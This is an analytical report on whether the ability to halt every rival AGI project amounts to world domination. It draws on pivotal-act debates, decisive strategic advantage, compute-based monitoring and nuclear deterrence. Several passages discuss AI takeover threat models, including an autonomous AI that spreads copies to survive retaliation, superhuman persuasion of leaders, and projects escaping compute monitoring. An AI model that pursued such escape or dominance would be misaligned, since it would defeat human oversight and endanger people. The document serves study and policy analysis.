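# Whether the ability to halt every rival AGI project already amounts to control of the world

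## The question and the three ideas behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build it, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September 2026 leaders at OpenAI were speaking openly of its arrival. Some writers on AI safety think that the first organisation to succeed will still be in danger from the others, because one of them may build a system that nobody can control. They have proposed that whoever first has a powerful and obedient AI should use it to stop all rival projects, which they call a "pivotal act". Most of the dispute over pivotal acts is about whether anyone ought to carry one out. There has been less attention to the position an actor is in once it can carry one out, whether or not it does.

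Suppose a laboratory could stop every rival AGI project tomorrow but says it will not. The rivals keep training their models, and governments keep collecting taxes. Does the laboratory already rule the world? Some might say yes, because the other projects continue only because it allows them to, and whoever decides which AIs exist decides most of what happens afterward. Others might say that closing a few dozen companies is much easier than defeating an army, and that the laboratory doesn't govern anyone with a power it leaves unused. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that anyone has this capability. The labs that Axios described wanted someone else to slow the race for them.

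### What counts as a pivotal act

The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on the risks of advanced AI. The fullest account of it is *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). The LessWrong forum's wiki now also has a copy. The entry defines a pivotal act as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky chose such a long horizon because he wanted a "guarded" term. He expected researchers to argue that whatever they were working on was somehow relevant to the fate of the world. Curing cancer does not qualify, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged, and neither does a step that raises the odds of a good outcome from 50% to 51%.

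In texts from before late 2021, "pivotal" covers disasters as well as successes. Building an AI that escaped control and turned everything within reach into paperclips, a stock example in the field, counted as a pivotal event too. This left researchers without a precise word for the successes alone, so they restricted "pivotal" to those, used "existential catastrophe" for the disasters and coined "astronomically significant event" for both.

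The meaning of "pivotal act" kept drifting after that. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), the LessWrong writer Raemon complained that some people were misusing the term for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. He had heard it discussed only from 2020 on, and thought most people had picked it up from context after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group closely associated with Yudkowsky, released a series of conversations in 2021.

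He had a point, because several of the acts on Arbital's list don't delay anyone. In the most developed example, an AI scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs them as computer simulations at 10,000 times normal speed. They would get through a century of research in less than four days, and might use it to work out how to make advanced AI safe. Meanwhile, every other laboratory carries on as before. The list also includes making some people much more intelligent than anyone now alive, which doesn't stop anyone either.

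Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a card game. The aces in the deck are superintelligences, AIs far beyond the best human minds, and red aces are good while black aces are fatal. A card that changes the mix from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, although the dealing continues. A joker that prevents anyone from ever drawing an ace stops the game, and Arbital describes it as hugely significant but "not necessarily good". So a pivotal act, in the original sense, doesn't have to halt any project, and an act that halts every project is not automatically pivotal.

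This report's question concerns only the ability to halt every rival AGI project. The nearest item on Arbital's list of pivotal acts is an AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, preferably for a limited time and with tolerable collateral damage. Common usage has settled close to this. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale's essay on how an AI lead might turn into world domination, describes a pivotal act as the unilateral use of an aligned AI to halt all competing projects. From here on, this report uses the term in that narrower sense, for an action that stops all rival AGI projects for long enough to change the outcome.

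A reply to Raemon's post conceded that a temporary halt can be "long enough", provided somebody knows how to turn the delay into lasting safety. For example, if humanity is secure once it has survived six years past the arrival of AGI, a six-year halt is enough. Without such a plan, the halt only postpones the danger.

A "pivotal capability" is the ability to perform an act of this kind, whether or not anyone uses it. The "holder" is whoever has that ability, which could be a company, a state, a faction inside either, or an AI system acting for itself.

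### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the other two ideas. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its possessor "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Under this definition, someone can have the advantage without using it. The advantage is also relative to what others have. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today.

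A pivotal capability requires an actor to be stronger than the world's AGI projects in whatever respect lets it shut them down, while a decisive strategic advantage requires it to be stronger than everybody, including governments that have armies and no interest in AI. The two might coincide in practice, if only something able to defeat the armies could stop the projects, but that is an empirical question that the definitions do not settle.

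Pimpale comes close to settling the question by definition. He finds Bostrom's definition too broad to apply, and instead says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when it has "the unilateral ability and plausible political will" to keep everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues to develop its own. This is nearly the same as a pivotal capability, but it covers all technology, not only AGI, and it requires the holder to keep advancing. An actor whose method of halting rival AI also wrecked its own would not qualify.

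The mention of political will is the odder departure. Pimpale acknowledges that Bostrom separated having an advantage from being willing to use it, but combines the two because, he argues, an option an actor would never take hardly counts as an advantage. His example is an engineered disease that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few, which a terrorist group might regard as a usable weapon and a democracy would not. Curiously, the definition that does most to equate halting rivals with dominating the world is also the one under which a laboratory's sincere refusal to act would matter most, because a laboratory that would never act has no decisive strategic advantage. Under Bostrom's definition, the laboratory's intentions don't affect whether it has the advantage.

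A singleton, by contrast, is defined in Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can "prevent any threats (internal or external) to its own existence and supremacy" and "exert effective control over major features of its domain", including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart, or even a moral code that everyone had come to follow and enforce. Bostrom allows that it could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal state does.

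According to Bostrom, all these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems, and the first such problem he lists is avoiding dangerous arms races. A race to build AGI that nobody can safely leave is one of these problems, and the laboratory could end it alone. That doesn't mean it could solve any others, and it is hard to see how the ability to shut down data centres would let it raise a tax or move a border. Bostrom defines both of the singleton's powers as things it can do, so a holder that isn't using its ability could still have both, depending on the case.

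Conversely, Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies as only a borderline case of an astronomically significant event. By that standard, ruling the world does not guarantee that anyone has dealt with the danger from AI, because that depends on what the ruler then does.

### From halting rivals to ruling the world

People tend to blur these ideas together in informal discussion. One example is a personal wiki page, also called *Pivotal act*, by someone trying to learn the vocabulary from conversation. Its guess at the meaning, marked with question marks, includes taking over the world, forming a singleton, and preventing others from doing either or from reaching AGI. The page also lists "pivotal capability vs pivotal act" among the things still to clarify.

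Having the capability to halt every rival AGI project is different from being willing to use it, using it, and ruling afterwards. The laboratory has the capability but has not used it. Its announcement is evidence, but not proof, that it is unwilling to, and it could become willing next year under a new chief executive or a frightened board. Even if it used the capability, ruling would be a further step. An actor could destroy every advanced AI chip on Earth, including its own, and then disband, leaving every government in place. If the resulting pause lasted long enough to matter, the actor would have performed a pivotal act without governing anyone.

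*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) treats threats and military action as two ways of using a decisive strategic advantage, and that seems right. A laboratory that orders its rivals to stop or face the consequences is already using its advantage. It is less clear whether a laboratory is doing so if it threatens nobody, but its capability is common knowledge and rivals start asking its permission unprompted. As for willingness, Bostrom thought that risk aversion, internal division and cost could each keep a human organisation from pressing an advantage, according to the summary of his argument in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*.

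The argument that the laboratory already rules the world has two steps. A pivotal capability gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, and an actor with a decisive strategic advantage is a singleton. Both are open to challenge.

Much of the chain's appeal comes from reasoning that runs the opposite way, from an overwhelming advantage to the ability to halt rivals. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise its opponents' defences with little effort. Its believers expect AI research done by AI to make any lead grow until nobody can catch up, and to give the leader similarly superior weapons. The leader could then forcibly stop every other AI program and so make its dominance permanent. An actor able to disarm every state can presumably close their laboratories, but the reverse follows only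 if closing the laboratories takes as much strength as disarming the states.

Halting every rival AGI project may well take the same strength as controlling the world. Some of the projects belong to governments or have their protection, and a government could treat an attack on a national AI program as an attack on the country. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building AGI at all, points out that winning the race requires stopping the other projects as well as being first. It considers doing this through military superiority, cyberattack, superhuman persuasion, or enough wealth to buy the other companies or even countries. An actor with enough of any of these could do a great deal besides halting AI research, though how much depends on the means. Buying out every competitor would leave a nuclear-armed state as dangerous as before, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) holds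 that superintelligence confers a decisive military advantage only if it undermines a nuclear power's ability to make credible threats of retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination over the losers.

According to Arbital's entry in the original literature on pivotal acts, the central problem in work on limited AI is to find a pivotal act that an AI could perform without being able to do various other things, so that it would be much safer to build. If such an act exists, a laboratory could have the ability to halt its rivals and little else. The entry acknowledges that the search is hard, since most interesting tasks seem to need general cognitive ability. Someone who gives up on the search has a reason to think the laboratory's power could not be confined to halting rivals. That is a stronger argument that the ability to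 halt rivals leads to control of the world than anything in the definitions.

Pimpale has a different argument for the same step. He argues that if an actor permanently halts its rivals' technology while continuing with its own, it will "eventually come to dominate the world", even if it could not do so on the day of the halt. This may be true, but the laboratory only has the option of halting its rivals and has not yet done so. If he is right, it could put itself on a path to dominance whenever it chose. That is less than already being dominant, but still far more than any company has had.

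The step from a decisive strategic advantage to a singleton looks shorter but is less clear. An advantage belongs to an actor, while a singleton is a way the whole world is arranged. Bostrom calls a singleton "a plausible outcome" of a decisive technological lead, which the leader could use to keep others from catching up, so on his account the singleton comes after the lead. A participant in Grace's online reading group on *Superintelligence* (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*) instead took a singleton to be any entity that has attained and keeps ultimate power, however little it uses. On that reading, an actor with a secure enough advantage is already a singleton, and the laboratory's promise to do nothing only describes how it will use the power it holds.

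The chain's starting point also requires more than the story of the laboratory establishes. A laboratory that could stop every rival tomorrow would still lack a pivotal capability if the rivals could replace their machines and start again in the spring, before the delay had changed anything.

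## What it takes to halt every rival project and keep it halted

To halt every other AGI project for long enough to matter, an actor has to find the projects, reach them, disable them, and keep anyone from rebuilding them. A laboratory whose rivals can resume work within months lacks the last of these abilities and may lack others. The actor also has to survive the reaction of governments, because a laboratory can't prevent rebuilding if its staff are in prison.

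The best-known AI companies are easy to find because they sell their models to the public, but military programmes are harder. An attack on the known laboratories would also give everyone else who wanted an AGI a good reason to work in secret.

The way to halt a project depends on who owns it. A court order works only where the court has authority, and an offer to buy works only on owners who will sell, which presumably excludes governments. A cyberattack has to get into networks that careful owners keep off the internet, and those owners would still have their backups and spare machines. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which wrecked perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Its makers designed it for one kind of equipment at a known site, and Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued enriching uranium.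 A much more capable AI might do much better, but it would have to succeed against dozens of organisations with different equipment at about the same time, since any that had warning could disconnect.

Physical methods take time to build. One engineer who joined the online debate about pivotal acts in 2022 estimated that thinking of a solution had been less than 1% of the work on any system he had helped to make, and the rest was building it, finding out why it failed and building it again. Ordinary electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive even before that period's chip shortage. An AI could shorten the design work but would still have to wait for deliveries. If he is right, even a laboratory with a good plan for halting its rivals doesn't have the capability until it has built the equipment, and the rivals may notice the new factory before then.

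Keeping the projects halted, unlike halting them, has no obvious end. Warehouses hold spare chips, factories make more, and people still know how to train the models. Even if the holder found a company and closed it through a friendly, legal buyout, the founders could take the money and start another.

Halting every rival project is harder than halting any one of them. Suppose the holder has a 99% chance of stopping each project, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of stopping all of them is then about 61% for 50 projects (0.99^50) and about 13% for 200. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 200, the holder would need a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 20,000 per project.

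The assumption of independence may be too pessimistic. If all the projects rely on the same few chip suppliers, a method that works against one will probably work against the rest, and the chance of stopping them all rises towards 0.99. But hidden projects lower that chance. If the projects are independent, and one of the 50 has an even chance of escaping while the other 49 are as easy to stop as before, the chance of stopping them all falls to about 0.31. How much a single survivor matters depends on how close it is to AGI.

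### Why Yudkowsky thinks nothing mild would work

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts". The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes the passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). A weak act is one that an AI can perform while "passively safe", meaning too limited to do serious harm even if something goes wrong. To be pivotal, the act must also prevent any other AI from destroying the world a year later.

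Yudkowsky reasons that if an AI that is safe because it is weak could halt every rival project, people could already do so without AI. They can't, because their opponents don't want to be stopped and are about as strong as they are. To overcome those opponents, they would need a system that can do things they couldn't have worked out themselves, and weakness would no longer keep such a system safe.

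His usual example of a strong enough act is to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train most AI models. He has called it a mild overestimate of the power required, and he likes the example partly because he can honestly tell anyone who is shocked by it that he wouldn't do it. The tiny machines needed to hunt down every chip would have to work in the open all over the Earth, which he thought harder to do safely than the easiest pivotal act he could think of. He did not describe the easier act. The example therefore shows roughly how much power he has in mind, but it is a poor basis for working out exactly what else the holder could do with it.

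The argument that nobody can do this now, so it must take a powerful AI, is open to some doubt, because some actors may already have the means but lack the will. In one of the discussions that followed, somebody asked whether the US government could bomb every advanced chip factory without using AI. This would leave existing chips intact, so it would work only if they were not enough for AGI, which looks unlikely in 2026. Bombing the factories is still a fair example of an act that needs no dangerous AI, but a poor example of one that needs little power, because the actor is a superpower with a powerful air force.

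Yudkowsky's argument is also about danger rather than dominance. An AI that could build self-copying machines might kill everyone by accident, but that would not give its owner control over anyone. The danger implies dominance only if the AI's abilities are general enough for the owner to use them for whatever it wants. Yudkowsky thinks they would be. He compares them to driving, where nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because the skill is the same.

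Others expected the first safely usable AIs to manage only a narrow set of tasks. One suggestion was an AI that reasons about physics within a small volume of space, produces a few specific machines there, and neither considers nor influences anything else. Its owner might be able to destroy chips and do little else. A critic objected that a government might send commandos or missiles, and that an AI with no knowledge of people could hardly defend its makers against them. The reply was that the team could move somewhere out of reach, such as the Moon. This does little to support the idea of a narrow capability, since a group that can move to the Moon before any government stops it is already very powerful.

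### Whether the holder would have to govern

The same disagreement had come up in the comments under Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), an earlier post that argues against laboratories planning to shut down their competitors by force. One commenter asked what the team was supposed to do after melting the GPUs. Every government on Earth would regard the team as an enemy and, unless it could defend itself, would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and resume a more hostile race. So the team would need an AI able to defeat all the world's militaries. After that, to keep society from collapsing, it would probably have to become the government, or else take over or persuade the existing ones. The commenter concluded that any real pivotal act would turn the team into an AI-powered world government.

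The person replying agreed that melting the GPUs once would not be pivotal, because somebody would also have to stop new ones being made, but said this would not necessarily take military strength. An AI might produce propaganda so effective that governments never turned hostile, or it might design tiny machines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to eradicate and do little else. The commenter objected that propaganda on that scale was just another way of becoming the government, and that people would find ways around whatever the machines recognised as a GPU. The person who suggested these methods said they were only meant to show the range of possibilities.

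Whether persuasion amounts to governing depends on how much persuading the governments need. An AI that could talk reluctant American and Chinese governments into closing their most valuable research programmes, and keeping them closed through changes of leader, could probably talk them into much else. If both governments already wanted a halt and needed only a good argument, the laboratory would have contributed very little, and the power to stop the projects would still belong to them.

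The self-sustaining machines are a better counterexample. Suppose the police arrest the whole team the day after it releases them. The machines would go on destroying chips, and nobody, including the team, could make them do anything else. The team would have had the ability to halt its rivals without gaining control of any government. The commenter's objection is practical but serious. Engineers would redesign their chips, so someone would have to keep updating the machines, and the team could not do that from prison.

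Critch wanted no single actor to hold the power to halt rival projects. He agreed with Yudkowsky about weak acts, and took this as a reason for no institution to attempt a pivotal act alone. In June 2022 he proposed that many states and companies might each build part of an "AI immune system". The internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices emitting non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses would physically shut down equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. He argued that this could come about piece by piece, without any one actor changing the whole world at once, but left aside whether it would be enough to make the world safe.

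Replying to Critch's post, Yudkowsky asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer in the world. He asked what violence it would inflict on countries that refused to submit their computers for monitoring, whether it would use AI drones to kill political leaders who stood in the way, and who would control the drones. He said that he talked about burning GPUs in order to be frank that these things are scary, and that vague proposals sound less scary than they are. Another commenter asked what a US-based network would do about a suspected rogue AI in China. Someone else pointed out that computers would have to do most of the monitoring, and that a superhuman hacker could probably break into any system complex enough for the job.

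Critch could reply that each state would run the emitters on its own territory, just as states already enforce many international rules themselves. But a country might refuse. If the others let it, AI projects can move there and the halt is incomplete. If they don't, together they can overrule any government on Earth, at least on this subject. That would be great power, but it would belong to a coalition, and no single member could use it without the others.

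### Finding rivals as training gets cheaper

All these schemes need a way to locate AI projects, and most proposals rely on computing power to do it. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which limits the number of places to look.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published figures that make this less reassuring. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms and argued that the amount of computing used in training is no longer enough to judge what a model can do, Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

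Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that many recent gains in ability came from better algorithms, and that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing went into Claude. Laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. Anyone relying on outside estimates to find and halt rival projects would therefore have misjudged even a company that sells its models openly.

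In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN called this really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying who has how much computing power. Another user replied that secret projects must be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov was more cautious, noting that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more. He guessed that matching Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, would still take about 10²⁶ operations with this year's better methods.

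The computing needed to reach a given level of ability also keeps falling. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least computing. It found that the computing required fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, compared with about threefold a year in earlier research covering 2012 to 2023. MIRI's calculation rests on outside estimates of training compute, and Anthropic says such estimates were too high for its own models, so the range deserves some caution.

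Even the slower rates would make a halt harder to maintain. If the computing needed falls threefold a year, a project that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ after about 25 months. At sixfold a year it would take about 15 months, and at sixtyfold about seven. The project could then run a tenth as many chips for the same time, so monitoring only the largest data centres would miss more projects each year. A successful halt would slow the trend, since rivals would lose the machines on which they test new methods, but they would still have the methods already published.

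A search for large training runs could also miss improvements to existing models. Radar Digital cites three versions of Claude Sonnet that did almost equally well in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, and Radar Digital attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A rival with a copy of a good model might improve it considerably without pretraining another. Kaplan would rather judge AI projects by what their finished models can do, using independent evaluators with access to the laboratories' internal processes. That may suit companies that agree to it, but a secret project would not let the evaluators in.

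### A one-time setback and a lasting veto

The phrase "able to halt every rival" covers two abilities. An actor can inflict a *one-time setback* if it can stop every existing project once. It has a *lasting veto* if it can stop any project, including ones that nobody has started yet, for as long as it chooses. A setback might still be a pivotal act if somebody could use the delay to make the world safe, but otherwise only a veto would be.

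A veto leaves more room for mistakes. If each of the 200 projects has a 0.99 chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all of them is 0.13. If the veto holder can make a second attempt against those it missed, with the same odds, that chance rises to 0.98. This works only if no surviving project finishes an AGI between the attempts, and if the misses were due to chance. A project that hid well enough to escape the first search will probably escape the second.

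The holder of a veto has to survive and keep enforcing it. Yudkowsky required a successful act to keep working after governments and other interested parties had reacted, including by building new chip factories or hiding their machines. Another participant in that discussion imagined Iceland as the holder. Iceland would need to keep other countries from bombing its AGI project, and to go on destroying new chips until humanity had worked out what to do next. The same participant thought it plausible that the whole world would give way for ten years or so after an overwhelming display of force, since great powers have sometimes been surprisingly wary of direct conflict. If so, a single blow might delay rivals for as long as a veto would. But giving way for ten years is a lot to expect of governments that have just lost most of their computing power.

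Someone else in the discussion suspected that anyone able to destroy chips indefinitely could just as easily set up a permanent security service to guard against dangerous AI. Such a service could close any data centre in any country, even if the local government objected. It would not collect taxes or settle borders, but no state today has that kind of power over all the others. A group that can only set its rivals back has no comparable power. It can do enormous damage once, but its rivals can then rebuild and the police can arrest its staff.

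A laboratory that can halt its rivals but leaves them alone may not keep its veto for long. The rivals go on training their models, and some may become too strong for it to stop. Yudkowsky expected in 2022 that two years after the leading actor became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, and the ability to stop rivals would presumably spread in a similar way. The laboratory will keep an unused veto only if it can stay ahead without using it.

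## Whether the same means would prevail against armed states

The simplest argument that a pivotal capability brings a decisive strategic advantage is the transfer argument, which starts from the projects that governments own or protect. A government that takes AGI seriously will guard its project about as well as it guards anything, so the holder of the capability has to get past the guards or into the networks to halt it. The government protects its army's communications, banks and power grid with the same kinds of guards and networks. A holder that can defeat them at the laboratory can therefore defeat them elsewhere, and a government without communications, money or electricity can't resist for long.

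The argument assumes that the holder's means would work on an army as well as on a laboratory. How plausible this is depends on the means. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists ways China might delay an American project to build superintelligence. The mildest are cyberattacks and anonymous sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables. More severe steps are, in ascending order, frequent assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the continental United States. Missiles and nuclear weapons can easily be used against armies too, because they are already weapons of war, and an actor that relies on them must already be a military power. But the ability to hire criminals to cut cables does not help an actor sink a submarine.

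The targets also differ. A large data centre stays in one place, uses a great deal of electricity and is full of delicate equipment, while armed forces expect to lose some of their equipment and go on fighting. Timing matters even more, because a holder that misses a laboratory can usually try again a month later, but an attacker that misses a nuclear-armed submarine may lose its own cities the same day.

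These differences will shrink if governments start protecting AI projects the way they protect weapons. Delaney mentions that projects could continue under attack by using hardened underground data centres or spreading training over many sites, though he thinks computing power is still centralised and fairly easy to sabotage. Stopping projects in today's data centres would be weak evidence that the holder could beat an army, but the evidence would be much stronger if governments had buried and scattered the projects first.

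### Fearon's case for nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon has made the most thorough case that an AGI would not let its owner dominate a nuclear-armed state. His essay "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" appeared in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Fearon uses "AGI" to include superintelligence. He writes mostly about conquest and coercion by states, so his argument has to be adapted a little to fit a laboratory that wants to close other laboratories.

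Fearon takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling the idea that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before then, a country's safety depended on the size of its forces, its economy and its allies. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have given it no noticeable ability to make the Kim regime stop its weapons programme. Fearon expects the wealth and weapons that AGI might bring to be about as little help in coercing a nuclear-armed state.

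To escape nuclear retaliation, the owner of an AGI would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before any could be launched, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", or stop practically all of them on the way. A first strike would have to hit submarines, lorry-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time, which involves thousands of uncertain steps. If an attack had 5,000 independent, essential steps and each had a 99.99% chance of working, the whole attack would succeed only about 61% of the time (0.9999^5000). A real attack could survive some failures, so its odds might be better, but the attacker wouldn't know the true figure. Fearon thinks that even an AGI could not reliably estimate the odds of an event that has never happened and that nobody can test.

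The weaker side also has many ways to make the attack harder, and most of them don't need AGI. A general could choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and no AI could predict the result, at least until the order goes out. A state that feared a perfect missile defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country and leave them there. Drug smugglers get through despite great efforts to stop them, and Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Russia, worried about American missile defences, is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that travels long distances by itself. A state could also isolate its nuclear command system more strictly from other networks and print its codes on paper. A cyberattack that got through would probably disable the weapons only for a while, and the attacker would still have to destroy them.

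Fearon makes one large exception, for an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. He considers this fanciful, and adds that a world with such an AI might have at least five worse problems than nuclear weapons. He also complains that some people who argue about AGI answer every countermeasure by imagining another ability. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show which abilities are impossible. His stronger point is that the defender only needs to leave the attacker in doubt, because the attacker needs to be nearly certain of success.

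### Computational limits on finding every weapon

Fearon draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which gives reasons from computer science to think that more data and better computers won't make a splendid first strike possible. The security scholar Herbert Lin explains the two main reasons in his review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025).

One problem is that the attacker's data may be false. A spy may be feeding the attacker disinformation, a sensor may be faulty, or a missile launcher may be a decoy. The attacker needs a theory about which data to ignore, but can't get a trustworthy one from the data, because the data supporting it might also be false.

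The other reason is computational complexity, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size. To find an enemy's forces, a computer must work out which arrangement of them would produce the sensors' readings, and many arrangements usually fit. If each of 20 vehicles may be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a million possibilities (2^20), and with 40 vehicles there are about a trillion. Extra sensors rule some of them out, but the computer must reconcile every new reading with all the others, and Geist argues that this work grows faster than anyone can add computing power. A clever program wouldn't have to check each possibility in turn, but the hardest cases might still take far longer to solve than the war would last.

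Lin points out that this result applies to the worst case, and that ordinary battlefields may be much easier. A computer can also often find a nearly optimal answer with far less work. These qualifications are serious for most military uses of AI, but they don't help an attacker much in a disarming strike, because the defender will try to create the worst case and a nearly complete strike is a failure. One submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in an interview with 80,000 Hours (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, 2026). Lin also notes that the defender can test its countermeasures against its own forces, while the attacker has to guess what they are.

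Decoys and disinformation could also help to hide an AI project, but a large training run is much harder to conceal than a submarine, which can stay silent for months and still do its job. Geist's argument is therefore a reason to think that disarming a nuclear state is harder than finding its AI laboratories, which further weakens the transfer argument.

### Superweapons and the conditions of deterrence

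Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays on the AGI race were widely read in Washington, has claimed that superintelligent AIs could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) think he could be right but are unsure, because nuclear weapons are a primitive technology and nobody can hack a bomb that isn't on a network.

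Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the subject of Delaney's essay, that a state controlling a superintelligence might build "superweapons" that call nuclear deterrence into question. They acknowledge that complete power over the world would probably require defeating that deterrence, and that this would be hard. Their main concern is that governments will fear such weapons enough to attack each other's AI projects, even if no one has built one.

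Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND suggested something similar in February 2025. The first of their five national security problems is that AGI might produce a "decisive wonder weapon" so suddenly that whoever had it first would gain a significant advantage. Mitre repeated this to the Senate Armed Services Committee the next month, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He imagined having a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of human programmers, at the touch of a button. Fearon discusses the same list and thinks a sudden wonder weapon is too unlikely to justify an arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

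A weapon can do great damage without being decisive. A million excellent programmers might shut down every bank in a country, but its nuclear-armed submarines could still strike back. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* offers a more exact test based on mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither side dares to attack because the other would destroy it in return. This condition assumes that the victim's leaders are able and willing to strike back, that enough of their weapons survive, and that the retaliation does harm the attacker cares about. A technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage only if it breaks at least one of these three assumptions. To dominate the world, the owner would have to do so for each of the nine nuclear-armed states.

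An attacker might break the first by killing the leaders, or by frightening or persuading them out of retaliating. States have prepared for the death of their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" containing the prime minister's instructions in case the government is destroyed. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a Soviet system that passes launch authority downward if an attack cuts off the leadership, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack endangering its command system would trigger an automatic nuclear launch. These arrangements make killing the leaders less useful to an attacker, but they make accidental war more likely.

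Persuasion is harder to assess. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a superhuman persuader would probably work well on an unaided person but much less well on leaders with their own AI advisers. A holder trying to shut down rival AI might shut down those advisers too. Even if they stayed in use, the halted projects could not keep improving them, so a halt lasting years might slowly weaken this protection.

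Fearon and Geist defend the second assumption, that enough weapons survive. The most promising way round it is to combine methods. A cyberattack might keep a government from giving orders for a few hours, during which the attacker could hunt the remaining launchers one after another instead of all at once. But testing the cyberattack on a real nuclear network could itself start a war. Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that even a 95% effective strike would change little. China has about 600 warheads, so 30 would be left, and few leaders would accept that risk.

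That leaves the harm that retaliation would do. Shelters or missile defences might reduce it, but they are expensive. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to be sure of destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. A commenter on that essay pointed out that an AI acting for itself could keep copies in many places, lose 99% of its machines and rebuild from the rest. The threat of retaliation would have little effect on such an AI if it did not need the people in the cities. A democratic government is much easier to deter, so the same means could give a decisive advantage to an AI system but not to the company that made it.

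All of this gives defenders time to adapt, and the case against Fearon is strongest when they have none. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that if the United States had acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. Winter-Levy agrees that AI could open "windows of vulnerability" if it improved faster than other states could respond. But the attacker also needs time to build the new weapons and train people to use them, and its leaders would have to trust an untried system to protect their own cities. A sudden wonder weapon is possible, but nobody has described one that clearly passes Pimpale's test. This makes it hard to accept the claim in the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* that the first-mover advantage of AGI dissolves the logic of mutual assured destruction.

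### The dilemma about retaliation

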